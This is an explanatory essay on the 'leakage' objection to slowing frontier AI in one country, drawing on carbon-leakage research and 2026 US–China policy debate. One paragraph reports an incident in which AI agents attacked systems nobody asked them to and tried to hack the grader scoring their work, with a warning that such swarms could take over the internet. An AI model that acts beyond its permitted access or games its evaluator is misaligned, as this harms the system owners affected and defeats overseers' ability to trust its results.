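# Does Slowing AI in One Country Shift the Risk Abroad? Leakage in Cost-Benefit Analysis

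## What is the leakage objection to slowing AI?

The leakage objection is an argument against slowing artificial intelligence in one country alone. According to this argument, if the United States holds its AI companies back, developers elsewhere, especially in China, will do some of the work instead. Those developers may be less careful, and the world could end up no safer than before. Climate economists call a similar problem carbon leakage, where limiting emissions in one country raises them in another.

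Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The harms people fear most from these models are large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that their makers can no longer control. All of these would spread beyond the country that built the model, so a government that wants to protect its citizens has to care about foreign developers too.

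Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. More compute generally allows a stronger model. Because advanced chips are physical goods, a government can withhold them from a rival more easily than it can withhold ideas.

Pacing means deliberately keeping frontier AI development below its maximum speed, while a pause or moratorium would stop it. Several people in the debate support pacing but reject a pause, and their positions make little sense if the two are confused.

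In a cost-benefit analysis, a government agency estimates the gains and losses from a proposed rule, in money where it can, and compares the result with doing nothing. Much of the gain from a rule that slows frontier AI would be a lower chance of catastrophe. An analyst who counts only the risk from domestic developers will overstate that gain if the rule also raises the risk from foreign ones.

### Countervailing risk and the three premises

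Regulators call this kind of side effect a countervailing risk, meaning a harm that a measure creates or enlarges while it reduces another harm. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the idea in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy. Aspirin, for example, relieves a headache but raises the chance of stomach bleeding. A sensible patient compares the two harms and considers whether a smaller dose or another painkiller would do, rather than rejecting aspirin because it carries a risk.

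Leakage is in one respect easier to analyze than the side effects of aspirin. The rule is meant to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and its side effect is to increase the risk that a different developer causes one, with largely the same victims. An analyst can subtract the added risk from the reduction without first deciding how many headaches are as bad as one stomach bleed.

For leakage to defeat a rule, three things have to be true:

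1. A domestic slowdown raises development abroad.
2. The development abroad is riskier than the development it replaces.
3. The added risk abroad is large enough to cancel the reduction at home.

Each of these three claims can be false even if the other two are true. Foreign developers may already be going as fast as their chips and money allow, in which case a slowdown elsewhere would not let them speed up. The work may move to a country whose developers are just as careful. Or careless rivals may speed up, but by so little that they add less risk than the rule removed.

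The leakage rate is a useful measure for the first premise. It is the extra frontier progress that a domestic rule causes abroad, divided by the progress the rule prevents at home. If a rule prevents ten months of progress at home and rivals gain two months because of it, the rate is 20%. People who say that China will do whatever America does not are assuming a rate of 100%, usually without saying so.

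### From regulatory flight to the pacing debate

The worry is about as old as the proposals to regulate frontier AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for safety standards and licences, Markus Anderljung and colleagues warned of "regulatory flight", in which developers might leave a strict country for a lax one. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned in its March 2025 comments for the White House's AI Action Plan that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In the same filing, OpenAI complained about a "patchwork" of proposed AI regulations. The company was asking for lighter rules on itself, which is a reason to check its claim but doesn't refute it.

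Flight and arbitrage both involve a company, data centre or research team relocating. By 2026 the usual worry in Washington was instead that Chinese developers would overtake American ones without anyone relocating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" of AI, greater than safety or job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also argued that the United States had to keep its lead because that lead made China willing to talk about AI.

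In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research (research done by AI systems themselves) through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Coordination matters to the leakage objection because a rival that slows down at the same time isn't picking up the work. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.

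Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

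The plan in the essay has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-level access so they can check its promises, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei held that the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead.

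Politicians answered within a day, mostly with the leakage objection or something close to it. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* that President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that there should be no moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Two days later he told reporters that the country would "lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He did favour independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

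Losing a lead is different from causing leakage. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, China would eventually pass the United States, but the American moratorium would not have added any progress abroad. The lost lead might still be a serious harm. It raises the leakage rate only if the new position brings Chinese developers customers, chips or researchers that let them go faster than they otherwise would have. It is unclear from Johnson's remarks whether he meant a lost lead or leakage.

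The other is that Johnson objected to a slowdown required by law, but not to a voluntary one. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said of the companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, likewise told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed permission. But if an American slowdown helps Chinese rivals, it does so whether it is voluntary or required by law. A voluntary slowdown has the advantage of being easier to reverse, but if only one company slows down, its domestic competitors can gain too. A page by Fudan University reports Anthropic's view that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. In January 2025, however, Sacks had complained, as Abiri notes, that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether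 China would do the same.

Bessent's own reply was milder than his June speech. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in mid-September he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China at talks that weekend. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both governments to go further and use those talks to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. On 3 October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In the Chinese account by 金融界, *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告* (2026), he complained that people who sound the alarm without offering solutions are not showing leadership. By November the two governments had a dialogue covering model testing and the reporting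 of serious incidents. It contained no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human researchers), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also took voluntary steps, including delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Yet Amodei rejects a pause in the same essay as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

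Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, accepts much of the leakage objection. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked him about the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed, he called it "absolutely correct". Anthropic likewise insists in a 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules for it. This is close to the premise that development elsewhere is more dangerous.

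Amodei disputes the last premise, that the harm abroad must cancel the gain at home. In the interview, he explains his reasoning with made-up numbers. If export controls on chips put America two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to work on safety and still be in front. This works only while America has a lead, and estimates put the actual lead at months rather than years. Amodei himself said that the approach might prove futile.

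### What the critics dispute

Other writers reject the objection at an earlier point. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. According to Abiri, this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which must hold. First, a burst of speed must turn into a lasting lead (the durable lead assumption). Second, safety rules must slow developers enough to matter (the low drag assumption, although it actually assumes that drag is high). Third, reaching the frontier first must add more security than hasty development takes away (the net security benefit assumption).

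Abiri disputes that a lead would be durable, pointing to how quickly rivals catch up. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If leads last for months, a country that drops its safeguards to move faster takes on a lasting risk for a temporary benefit. But Johnson could cite the same figures to argue against slowing, because a narrow lead is easy to lose. Which reading is right depends on how much the lead is worth, which brings the argument back to the net security benefit.

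Abiri's evidence on drag comes mostly from other industries. A British scheme that let financial firms test new products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress passed a series of reforms beginning in 1992. Abiri also relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than to digital regulation. Abiri concedes that bad rules do cause drag, citing the Dodd-Frank Act's reforms of American banking, which raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year.

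If a rule doesn't slow AI development, it leaves no forgone progress for anyone abroad to make instead, so the first premise of the leakage objection doesn't hold. This is a good defence of audits and incident reports, but a much weaker defence of pacing, which is meant to slow development. A supporter of pacing cannot consistently cite Abiri's evidence that regulation is quick and painless while promising an extra year or two for safety research.

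Abiri also disputes the premise that work in China would be riskier. China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, with security assessments before release, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months to complete one. Abiri calls the picture of Chinese AI as a "wild west" largely a myth. Abiri has a point, but the same article describes how Beijing dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules, and it quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks that a lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. The Chinese rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values", and checking what a chatbot says about politics can delay its release by months without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

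The most direct challenge to the first premise comes from two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026). In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published on the legal site Lawfare in May, they argue that "race" is the wrong word because military AI is an open-ended build-up of capabilities with no finish line. One side could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling the other. They also argue that a leader who goes faster in AI often speeds up its rivals too, so it may not pull ahead the way a runner would.

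Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Knowledge also spreads through published papers, theft, and researchers who change jobs. If faster American progress speeds up Chinese developers, an American slowdown should slow them somewhat, and the leakage rate could even be negative. Arbel and Tokson add that racing by one country frightens the other's government into racing too, which is another reason a slowdown in one could slow the other.

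The o1 story shows that followers catch up quickly once a leader has shown what works, but not that they would stand still without one. Arbel and Tokson observe that o1 shifted the contest from chips towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories "could innovate rather than follow". They also name technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They allow that an AI lead might last in one case, if a system improves itself at an exponential rate, but in May they doubted that returns would be that strong. Amodei's September essay describes AI speeding up its own development, which makes this exception harder to dismiss, though faster progress at the leading companies does not yet prove that rivals cannot catch up.

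Arbel and Tokson want the benefits of an American lead weighed against the costs of getting it, in the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that drugs, cars and power plants go through. They don't think a lead is worthless, but they object that talk of a race cuts the analysis short.

Some of the evidence for their view comes from the administration. On 15 September, the day Johnson warned reporters about losing the edge to China, Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models, which means they train their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He concluded that America needs more open-source AI. But if Chinese developers rely on American models in this way, a slower American frontier would also give them less to copy. None of the politicians said how much Chinese progress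 depends on copying and how much Chinese laboratories could achieve with their own chips and ideas, and the critics gave no figure either.

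## What has climate policy learned about carbon leakage?

Climate economists have published estimates of carbon leakage since at least 1993. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so they can subtract the rise in foreign emissions from the domestic cut. Months of AI progress are harder to subtract in this way, because a month of progress may be riskier in one laboratory than in another.

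### The leakage rate

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, gives the usual definition:

carbon leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the countries that act ÷ cut in emissions inside them

Suppose a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 50 million tonnes a year, and emissions in the rest of the world rise by 6 million tonnes because of it. The leakage rate is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%, and world emissions are 44 million tonnes lower. At a leakage rate of 100%, the tax would leave world emissions unchanged, and above 100% it would raise them.

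Economists compare both changes with what would have happened without the tax, not with the year before. If foreign emissions would have grown by 200 million tonnes without the tax but grow by 206 million with it, only the extra 6 million is leakage. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the tax, so every leakage rate depends on an estimate.

### How emissions move abroad

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits to emit. It distinguishes several channels of leakage, which can operate at the same time and in opposite directions.

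Politicians and lawyers mostly worry about lost competitiveness. A carbon price makes steel more expensive to produce in the regulated country. Steelmakers there raise their prices, and some customers switch to imports. Foreign mills that pay nothing for their carbon then produce more. Some production and its emissions have shifted abroad, even though nobody has moved a factory. If the foreign mills burn more coal per tonne of steel, emissions abroad can rise by more than they fall at home.

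Investment moves more slowly. A company that has paid for a blast furnace will usually keep running it despite a carbon price, but it may build the next one in another country. Studies of Italian and German firms found a stronger effect in industries that trade a lot and have less capital tied up in one place.

Emissions can also leak through the world market for fuel, even if no firm loses customers. When the regulated countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall, and people elsewhere buy more. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, points out that the extra buying pushes prices back up, so total emissions are unlikely to end up higher than before. This leakage can still be large. Kuik and Gerlagh, whose 2003 model the IPCC describes, estimated leakage of 11% from the Kyoto Protocol and concluded that lower world energy prices were the main cause.

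A carbon price can reduce emissions abroad by giving firms a reason to develop cleaner equipment, which foreign firms may then buy or copy even if their own governments don't require it. If this effect is larger than the effects that raise emissions abroad, leakage is negative, meaning that global emissions fall by more than domestic emissions.

### The case for negative leakage

Reyer Gerlagh and Onno Kuik examined the technology argument in a model of the world economy. Many such models include trade in goods and fuel but hold technology abroad fixed. Gerlagh and Kuik let energy-saving methods spread from countries with a climate policy to those without one, and found that even moderate spillovers could make leakage negative.

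None of the observational studies in the review by Chen and colleagues directly measured the spread of clean technology. The nearest evidence comes from Japan, where companies covered by the carbon markets of Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at facilities outside those schemes, perhaps because a firm that learns to save energy at one site can apply the same methods at others. This is weak evidence about whether a competitor in another country would follow.

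*Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes how taxing some firms' emissions can also reduce emissions at untaxed firms, without new technology. A taxed firm cuts its emissions by replacing fuel with labour and capital, for instance by hiring engineers and installing better equipment. Some of that labour and capital comes from untaxed firms, which then produce and emit less. The effect is strongest when taxed firms can easily replace fuel with labour and capital, and their customers cannot easily switch to untaxed goods.

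Leakage also depends on fuel suppliers. If they keep selling nearly as much when the price falls, others will burn most of the fuel that taxed firms give up. Winchester and Rausch raised this point in 2013. Negative leakage is possible in theory, but leakage is positive in most forecasts.

### What the models forecast

Most forecasts use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate many markets across the world economy at once. The modeller adds a carbon price in some countries, lets other prices adjust, and calculates the change in emissions everywhere. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) compared several of these models using the same data and policy, in which a group of developed countries cuts world emissions by 10%. The leakage rates ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%.

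Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Without measures at the border, leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because 14 of the studies appeared in a single special issue of one journal and most used the same trade database. Branger and Quirion also note that modellers compare their results with the existing literature and can adjust their settings, which may bring the estimates closer together.

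One well-known forecast, Babiker (2005), *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, is far outside this range. It found rates as high as 130%, which would mean that climate policy in rich countries raises global emissions. Babiker assumed that a few large firms make energy-intensive goods, that they respond strategically to one another, and that their costs per unit fall as they produce more. The highest rates also require that buyers see no difference between domestic and foreign goods. A foreign plant with a small cost advantage then wins many customers, which lowers its costs further and wins it still more. With less extreme assumptions, the same model gave rates as low as 25%.

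The IPCC thought such high rates unlikely in practice. The energy-intensive industries that could move produce only 15–20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions. Transport costs and local market conditions favour producers close to their customers, and governments tend to exempt vulnerable industries before they leave. These are good reasons to doubt a rate of 130% for a whole economy, but weaker reasons to doubt it for a single industry that sells a standard product worldwide.

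Forecasts for particular industries are higher. In one model of the world cement industry, leakage was 29% with a European carbon price of about $50 a tonne. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative estimate of 25–30% or much more for European steel, unless the regulated firms become substantially cleaner.

The 2026 review by Chen and colleagues found a mean forecast leakage rate of 27%, about twice the earlier averages, with forecasts ranging from −8% to 90%. The mean is higher partly because the review includes more models of single industries and energy markets, which leave out adjustments in the rest of the economy. General equilibrium models, which include those adjustments, gave rates about 17 percentage points lower, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their average to other schemes.

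The forecast leakage rate falls by almost 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a policy covers. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. The obvious reason is that production has fewer places to go. But it also matters which countries join, and a small group that includes the main competitor may limit leakage more than a larger group without it.

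### What researchers have measured

The Kyoto Protocol let researchers check the forecasts. It set binding emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, but none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. If Kyoto caused leakage, countries without targets should have started to emit more carbon making goods for export to countries with targets.

In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) tested for leakage using trade data for 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They counted the emissions from making each product and its inputs, such as the electricity used to make aluminium. Countries had chosen whether to accept emissions targets, and those that found it easy may already have had different trade patterns. To address this, Aichele and Felbermayr controlled for everything that affected a country's trade with all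 its partners in a given year, then compared its trade with partners that had accepted targets and its trade with those that had not.

Countries with emissions commitments under the Kyoto Protocol imported goods from uncommitted countries that embodied about 8% more carbon in total than they would have without the protocol. Those imports were also about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was larger in basic metals and paper, while wood products seemed unaffected.

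The 8% is the increase in carbon imports from uncommitted countries, not a leakage rate, which would divide the extra foreign emissions by the domestic cut. Aichele and Felbermayr say that their result cannot be compared with the model forecasts. The estimate also depends on the method, falling to about 2% when they looked at changes from one year to the next and to about 3% when they left out China and the former communist countries.

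In a companion study, Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by 7% but did not reduce their carbon footprints, which include the emissions behind imported goods. This suggests that imports made up for most of the domestic cut. But the study uses membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto targets. This method works only if whatever led countries to join the court did not affect their emissions in any other way.

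Evidence from the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is more reassuring. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined the carbon content and monetary value of trade, using four measures of how strict the scheme was for each industry, and found no evidence of leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) looked for leakage within companies that operate both in Europe and elsewhere, since these could shift production without building anything new. It concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage.

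Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, found some carbon leakage using newer data. The scheme had raised the carbon content of Europe's imports, although the total carbon in its trade rose only moderately. Chen and colleagues pooled the studies of international trade that they considered reliable and could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

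For investment, by contrast, Chen and colleagues pooled four studies and found a clear shift away from regions with carbon markets. China's pilot schemes, which covered particular cities and provinces, drove investment to other parts of China and abroad within about three years, even though the average price was only $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide. These studies count investments or subsidiaries rather than tonnes of carbon, so their results cannot be converted into a leakage rate. They suggest that researchers who look only at trade may be looking too early, because a new factory abroad cannot export until it is built.

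Emissions from electricity also leak, at least between American states. Under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market of several north-eastern states, power companies bought more electricity from outside the scheme, mainly from nearby gas plants. Because gas emits less carbon than coal, this could reduce total emissions even though some moved outside the scheme. A model of California's scheme forecast a leakage rate of 45%.

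### Why forecasts and measurements disagree

Free permits are probably the best-known explanation for why measured leakage has been lower than many forecasts. In the early phases of its carbon market, the EU gave vulnerable industries most of their permits for free. A firm that emits less can sell the permits it doesn't need, but a firm that closes its European plant stops receiving them, so it has a reason to stay. The EU also issued more permits than firms needed, which kept the price down. The measurements therefore reflect the protection that governments gave exposed industries, which many forecasts leave out.

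Low carbon prices are another common explanation for the lack of evidence for leakage. Pirlot argues that this lack doesn't make leakage a myth, since climate policies may simply have been too weak to cause much of it. This is plausible, but price alone does not explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between the carbon price and the forecast leakage rate, and investment in China moved even at a very low price. An industry's structure and whether its firms can easily move elsewhere may matter more.

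The two kinds of study also cover different effects. General equilibrium models include the fall in world fuel prices, which trade studies can hardly detect because it reaches every country at once and leaves no unaffected group for comparison. But many of the models assume that capital stays where it is, so they leave out the shift in investment, for which the measured evidence is strongest. The measurements alone therefore don't show that the forecasts are exaggerated.

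### When a cap abroad absorbs leakage

Pirlot, a legal scholar, argues that leakage threatens the climate goal only under some kinds of international agreement. It is a threat under an open regime, which has no binding ceiling on total emissions. If a steelworks moves from a country with a strict target to one with no target, its emissions add to the world total. The threat does not arise under a closed regime, where total emissions have a binding ceiling, usually made up of national limits.

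Suppose a rich country must cut its emissions to zero, while a small developing country may emit up to 5 million tonnes a year. If a factory moves from the rich country to the developing one, emissions from that industry rise in the developing country, which must then cut emissions from other sources to stay within its limit. The rich country loses jobs, but global emissions stay within the agreed ceiling.

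Many economists have argued that leakage will remain an environmental problem until all countries adopt similar policies, such as a global carbon price. Pirlot argues instead that countries' limits can differ widely as long as they are binding. By this standard, the Kyoto Protocol prevented leakage among the countries with targets, but not to other countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement comes closer to meeting the standard because all its members must take some action. But it sets no binding ceiling on world emissions and does not oblige countries to achieve their announced targets, so leakage can still undermine it.

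This argument depends on compliance. A country that is losing factories may decide to miss its own target, and the regime is then no longer closed. Pirlot acknowledges this. The argument mostly turns leakage into a problem of negotiation and enforcement rather than removing it. The same would be true of an agreed limit on AI development.

Under a binding cap, one country's extra emissions cuts can let others emit more. When a government in the EU's carbon market closes its coal plants, it frees up permits that firms in other member states can buy and use. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface in another. According to *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021), the effect was 100% under the fixed cap that the EU had before 2018, so every tonne that one country saved with an extra policy was emitted elsewhere in the scheme. The EU has since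 introduced a reserve that takes surplus permits off the market, so part of an extra national cut can now last.

### The EU's border adjustment in 2026

A border adjustment deals with lost competitiveness more directly than free permits do. It keeps the domestic carbon price and charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Free permits weaken the incentive to cut emissions, which becomes a serious drawback as a country's targets get stricter.

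The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, moved from a reporting phase to charges on 1 January 2026. Importers start buying certificates for that year's goods in February 2027. *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*, by Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, explains that the charge covers the difference between the carbon price in the EU and the price in the country of origin. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the European price is €80 and the foreign mill has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer owes 2 × €70, or €140 per tonne of steel, minus a deduction for the free permits that European mills still receive. Under the law as adopted, those permits shrink each year and end in 2034.

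EU officials cannot easily find out how much carbon a foreign factory released to make a particular shipment. The EU therefore applies its carbon charge on imports to only a few industries, including steel, cement and aluminium, and accepts standard figures in place of actual emissions. This makes the system workable, but a foreign mill has less reason to cut its emissions if its customers pay the same charge either way.

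In models, border adjustments reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. Böhringer and colleagues found that they lowered average leakage from 12% to 8%, and Branger and Quirion found a reduction of 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Neither result describes the EU's scheme exactly. Böhringer and colleagues modelled an adjustment that also refunds domestic firms' carbon costs on exports, but the EU's law provides no such refund, so European steelmakers remain at a disadvantage in foreign markets. A charge on imported steel also does not prevent leakage caused by cheaper fuel on world markets.

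A border adjustment also shifts some of the cost of climate policy to other countries. In the same models, countries that adopted climate policies lost three times as much income as those that did not, but with the adjustment, the losses were about equal. This puts pressure on other governments to act, and Pirlot notes that an exporting country can keep the revenue from the charge by introducing its own carbon price. But poorer countries accepted the Paris Agreement partly because it expects less of them, and a charge that ignores this could lead some to retaliate or withdraw.

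### Industry warnings and differences between industries

Companies and governments have often cited leakage as a reason not to act, and courts have sometimes asked for proof. In a Dutch case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the government defended its weak emissions target partly by arguing that stricter measures would push emissions abroad. The Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected this argument in 2018 because the government had not shown that leakage would occur.

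In February 2019, an Australian court rejected a similar argument that, if Australia refused a proposed coal mine near Gloucester, other countries would produce the coal under lower environmental standards. This argument comes close to assuming perfect substitution, in which any activity prevented in one country is fully replaced elsewhere. The court saw "no inevitability" that India or Indonesia would approve a new mine instead, and thought they might follow Australia's lead.

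Industry warnings about leakage are predictions, not measurements, and the companies that issue them stand to gain from lighter rules, as OpenAI did when it warned about regulatory arbitrage. But European measurements showing little leakage do not prove that manufacturers there were wrong, because many manufacturers received the protection they had asked for. A better test would compare similar industries with and without that protection, at carbon prices high enough to raise their costs substantially.

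A single leakage rate for a whole economy is of limited use because leakage differs between sectors. Policies aimed at housing may cause leakage only through the fuel market, since houses cannot be moved abroad. Basic metals and electricity are easier to replace with imports if ships or power lines can deliver them. According to several studies in the review by Chen and colleagues, even the official indicators that governments use to decide which industries need protection often miss such differences. An estimate for AI would also have to distinguish between parts of the industry, because data centres, research teams and published methods differ in how easily they cross borders.

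## By what routes could AI development leak?

A rule that slows AI in one country can speed up work abroad if developers leave, customers switch to foreign rivals, or chips and researchers become available to those rivals. Foreign governments may also respond with new policies. But the same rule can slow foreign developers by giving them less to copy, and other countries may adopt similar rules. The leakage rate is the net result, so it can be negative even if some companies move abroad.

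### Relocation

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an article by Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, compares developers who leave to avoid safety audits with merchants who landed their goods in the next jurisdiction to avoid a king's tax.

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expected AI companies to imitate offshore finance. He imagined a firm that wants to influence a neighbouring country's election with misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda could license the model from Ireland, buy training data from a country with weak privacy law, and run everything in a leased Brazilian data centre. This is plausible for a small model, but training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, which is much harder to set up in a new country than a shell company.

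Some digital businesses can move at little cost. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) looks at initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens online. After the US securities regulator signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, issuers could shift their sales to Europe cheaply because buyers could reach them from anywhere. Frontier AI developers are less mobile because they depend on particular buildings and power supplies.

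Whether moving helps a developer depends on what the rule covers. Rules that apply only where a company trains its models are easy to escape. Josephson noted in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Google listed no data centres in California but had two just across the border in Nevada. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms can avoid a tax on data centres by computing elsewhere, and suggests taxing consumption, which is harder to move. The EU's AI Act covers models that companies sell in Europe, wherever they train them. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some scholars read the Act's wide reach as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating.

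For relocation to cause much leakage, the rule must depend on where development takes place, and another country must have enough chips and electricity. The home government must also let the developer leave with its technology. If all these conditions hold, relocation speeds up progress abroad, but probably by less than the amount of work that moves, because moving takes time and money.

### Customers and revenue

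Suppose an American rule delays a new model by six months. Some customers who would have bought it choose a Chinese model instead, and the Chinese developer spends the extra revenue on chips and researchers. This is displacement, because work has shifted abroad even though nobody has moved. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Chinese models are often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Many customers could therefore realistically switch.

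Governments can push customers to other suppliers without slowing development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Foreign businesses that relied on these models then had good reason to look for another supplier.

Customers lost to foreign rivals add to leakage only if those rivals can turn the extra revenue into faster progress. A Chinese developer will gain little from more revenue if it cannot buy enough advanced chips at any price, but much more if it only lacks the money to buy them.

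Displacement also depends on the size of a company's lead. A company whose model is far better than any rival's can delay its next model and keep most of its customers, but if a rival is only slightly behind, even a short delay may lose them.

### Chips and researchers

If pacing reduces American demand for chips, more are left for everyone else. Carbon leaks through the fuel market in the same way. In its 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic describes a scenario in which China catches up with or even overtakes America "on the back of American compute". Export controls can prevent this to the extent they work, but developers in countries the controls don't cover could still buy the chips.

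A short slowdown would probably free few chips for use abroad. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. Existing data centres would stay in America, where companies could use them to serve customers or test models. A long slowdown would matter more, because companies might cancel future orders.

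Researchers' moves are harder to predict. Some may leave for a foreign laboratory if their employer slows down, taking their knowledge of their old employer's methods with them. But a rule that requires more testing and better security also creates jobs for researchers at home. This resembles the negative leakage that Baylis and colleagues described, in which taxed firms draw workers and capital away from untaxed ones.

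### How foreign governments respond

A foreign government could use the slowdown to race ahead, or relax its own rules to attract developers. It could also slow its own industry, and this could outweigh all the other routes because a government can restrict every developer in its country at once.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Castillo and Chan. But Amodei also called in the essay for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so the reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown without those restrictions.

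Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) doubts that China would agree to slow down when it is so close to catching up. It reports that in July Beijing launched its own organisation for international cooperation on AI instead of waiting to join a Western effort. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety institute, collects more encouraging statements, such as President Xi Jinping's call for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". The memo shows that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, at least in public, but Xi's words don't commit China to slower development.

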